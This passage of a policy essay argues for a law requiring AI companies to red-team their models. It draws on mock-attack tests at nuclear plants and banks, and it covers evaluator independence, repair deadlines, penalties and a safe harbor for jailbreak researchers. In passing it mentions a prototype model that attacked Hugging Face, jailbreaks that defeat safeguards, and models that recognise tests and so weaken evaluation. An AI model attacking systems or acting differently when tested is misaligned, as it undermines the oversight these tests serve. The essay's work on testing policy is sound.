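American nuclear plants have a longer and more troubled history of such tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends mock attackers, with laser equipment instead of live weapons, to try to reach the parts of a plant whose destruction could release radiation. The commission defines the kind of attacker a plant must be able to resist, so plants can't prepare only for weak ones. A 2005 law requires these exercises at least every three years.

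Before that law, plants had a test only about once every eight years. GAO reported in 2003 that plants used more guards during tests than on a normal day, and that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded nearly half of the plants. The 2005 law required the commission to deal with such conflicts of interest.

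The Energy Department's tests at its own weapons sites had a similar problem. In 2004 the department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 test. The inspector general called the test results tainted and unreliable.

An AI company could likewise watch the testers' accounts more closely than usual, or train the model on questions like theirs. The best protection is to let almost nobody on the defending side know that a test is under way, as in DORA's tests and GAO's covert test.

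The three-year interval would be too long for AI. Anthropic's last two releases were ten weeks apart, and at that pace a company could release 15 models between tests. An AI law should require a test whenever the model or its safeguards change, as well as at set intervals.

A more important difference is that a chemist often can't prove that a model's answer would work, whereas an observer can see whether a mock attacker reached a reactor's controls, and a tester who breaks into a bank can prove it. Tests of banks and nuclear plants are therefore better guides for testing an AI company's safeguards than for assessing the knowledge its models can provide.

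### Drafting the duty

Anthropic's thresholds are a reasonable start for deciding whom the law covers. Because they depend on size, they remove most of the objection about cost. But Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less computing power in future, so the regulator should also be able to add a developer whose model performs as well on dangerous tasks as the models already covered. The duty should normally fall on the company that trained the original model. A business that adapts that model for customer service shouldn't have to hire a virologist to test it, unless the business removes the safeguards.

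The law should require red-teaming when a model is materially more capable or its safeguards are materially weaker. Anthropic proposes nearly the same trigger for publishing a system card, but only when a company makes the model generally available. That condition would not cover a model like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so the law should also require tests before a company uses a new model widely inside its own systems. Between red-teaming campaigns, it could require companies to test their live classifiers daily with known bad requests.

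Choosing the domains is hard. Anthropic's framework lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It leaves out chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, and the conventional bombs that GAO's investigators asked about. The unsigned framework would cover weapons of mass destruction. American criminal law counts an ordinary bomb as one, but the paper probably uses the term to mean biological and nuclear weapons.

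A short, fixed list of domains to test gives companies certainty but encourages them to ignore everything else. The law could name a few domains for every model and reserve part of each campaign, perhaps a fifth of the testers' time, for whatever the testers think the list has missed. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies and none did well on this kind of open-ended search, so a legal duty could improve on current practice.

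Testers need access to a helpful-only version of the model and the finished product, with enough time and information to learn which safeguard stopped an attack. Anthropic's proposal would give an evaluator the company's most capable models, the unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to questions, but it doesn't clearly include a helpful-only version. The law should also make companies record which version the testers used and how it differs from the released version.

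An evaluator has little independence if the company being evaluated chooses it. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, at least when the stakes are high. It also raises the possibility of paying evaluators from a common industry fund and requiring them to wait before taking a job with a developer. The Federation of American Scientists wants a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. Random assignment is probably the most valuable of these ideas, because evaluators have little reason to be lenient if leniency can't win them repeat work. It would have prevented Wackenhut's conflict of interest at the nuclear plants.

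The full results should go confidentially to the regulator, and the public should get a summary. The summary should always include the number of attempts and successes, the languages used and the hours the specialists spent. Outsiders could then judge how thorough the search was, which OpenAI's summary for Astra did not let them do. The regulator could also warn other companies when a jailbreak is likely to work on their models, which a tester may be forbidden to do by a non-disclosure agreement.

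Companies will report more if a report can't immediately be used against them. The Australian review of the OpenAI incident recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement did not mention limits on how officials could use the information. A law could bar regulators from basing a fine on a company's prompt report of a fault, while leaving victims free to sue.

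Deadlines for repairs should depend on severity. For a serious finding, the company could have a few days to put temporary protection in place, such as blocking the affected requests, and 30 days to make a lasting repair. The original testers would then try to defeat the repair. If the company missed the second deadline, it would have to keep the affected ability switched off. An independent expert should settle disputes over severity, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. For a model with downloadable weights, all repairs have to come before release.

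Penalties need the most care, because badly designed ones would make the tests worse. If a company pays a fine whenever testers find something, it will want testers who find nothing. The law should punish a company for skipping a test, lying about it, obstructing testers or failing to fix a known fault, but not for the fault itself. Anthropic suggests penalties that rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. California's fixed maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue for the companies its law mainly covers.

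A power to block releases creates the same temptation on a larger scale, since a company could then lose months of sales because of a finding. This is the main reason to establish independent testers first. A government could reasonably begin by blocking a model only when the company has skipped the required tests or has not fixed a severe, reproduced finding. Officials can check both conditions without an agreed measure of danger. A general duty to pass the tests should wait until specialists agree much more than they do now on what counts as a dangerous result.

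### Legal protection for outside researchers

A legal duty on companies to red-team their models would not protect a researcher who finds a jailbreak without being invited to test. Companies' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so the researcher may lose their account or face a claim for breach of contract. In the United States, a company might also try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under that act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers someone who persuades a chatbot to discuss poisons.

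In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The company would still decide who counts as a genuine researcher, often just after that person has embarrassed it. A law could give that decision to the regulator or a court.

An attacker would also claim to be doing research, so a legal defence should depend on conduct. The researcher should stop once the flaw is clear, leave other people's data alone, report promptly to the company or the regulator, and keep the dangerous answer private. Someone who collected answers for months and claimed to be a researcher only after a ban would not qualify.

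Suspended accounts need a different solution, because a company can't be expected to ignore what looks like someone building a weapon. Researchers could register in advance with the regulator instead of the company. If the company knew which accounts were theirs, it could treat them differently, and the test would no longer show how it treats strangers. The company would suspend a researcher's account as usual, then restore it once the regulator confirmed who the researcher was. This would also test whether the company's monitoring works, much as a bank's control team can watch how unsuspecting colleagues respond to a test.

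The defence should not cover people working alone on tests that involve sexual images of children or the design of nuclear weapons. The law should leave those tests to authorised organisations. For most other subjects, protecting outsiders probably costs less than any other clause in the law, because it needs no new inspectors. It also brings in people whom neither the company nor the regulator would have thought to hire.

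### Weaknesses no clause can mend

A law can make companies search harder and report more honestly, but a test that finds no problems still doesn't prove a model is safe. Ministers who have passed a testing law may be tempted to tell the public that tested models are safe, and companies will welcome that claim.

When specialists don't know whether a model's answer about cutting-edge chemistry would work, a legal standard can't settle the question either. The regulator could ask for more opinions or pay for laboratory work on harmless substitutes, but sometimes the right finding will be "unclear". The law should let evaluators report that, because a form with only "pass" and "fail" would force them to guess.

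A model that recognises tests is as much a problem for government evaluators as for the company's own. AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, as saying that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. Unannounced tests can keep the company from identifying the examiner, but the model could still recognise a test from the messages it receives.

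A national law is also hard to enforce against a foreign developer that does no business in the country and publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The government could punish local companies for hosting the model, but by then attackers may have their own copies.
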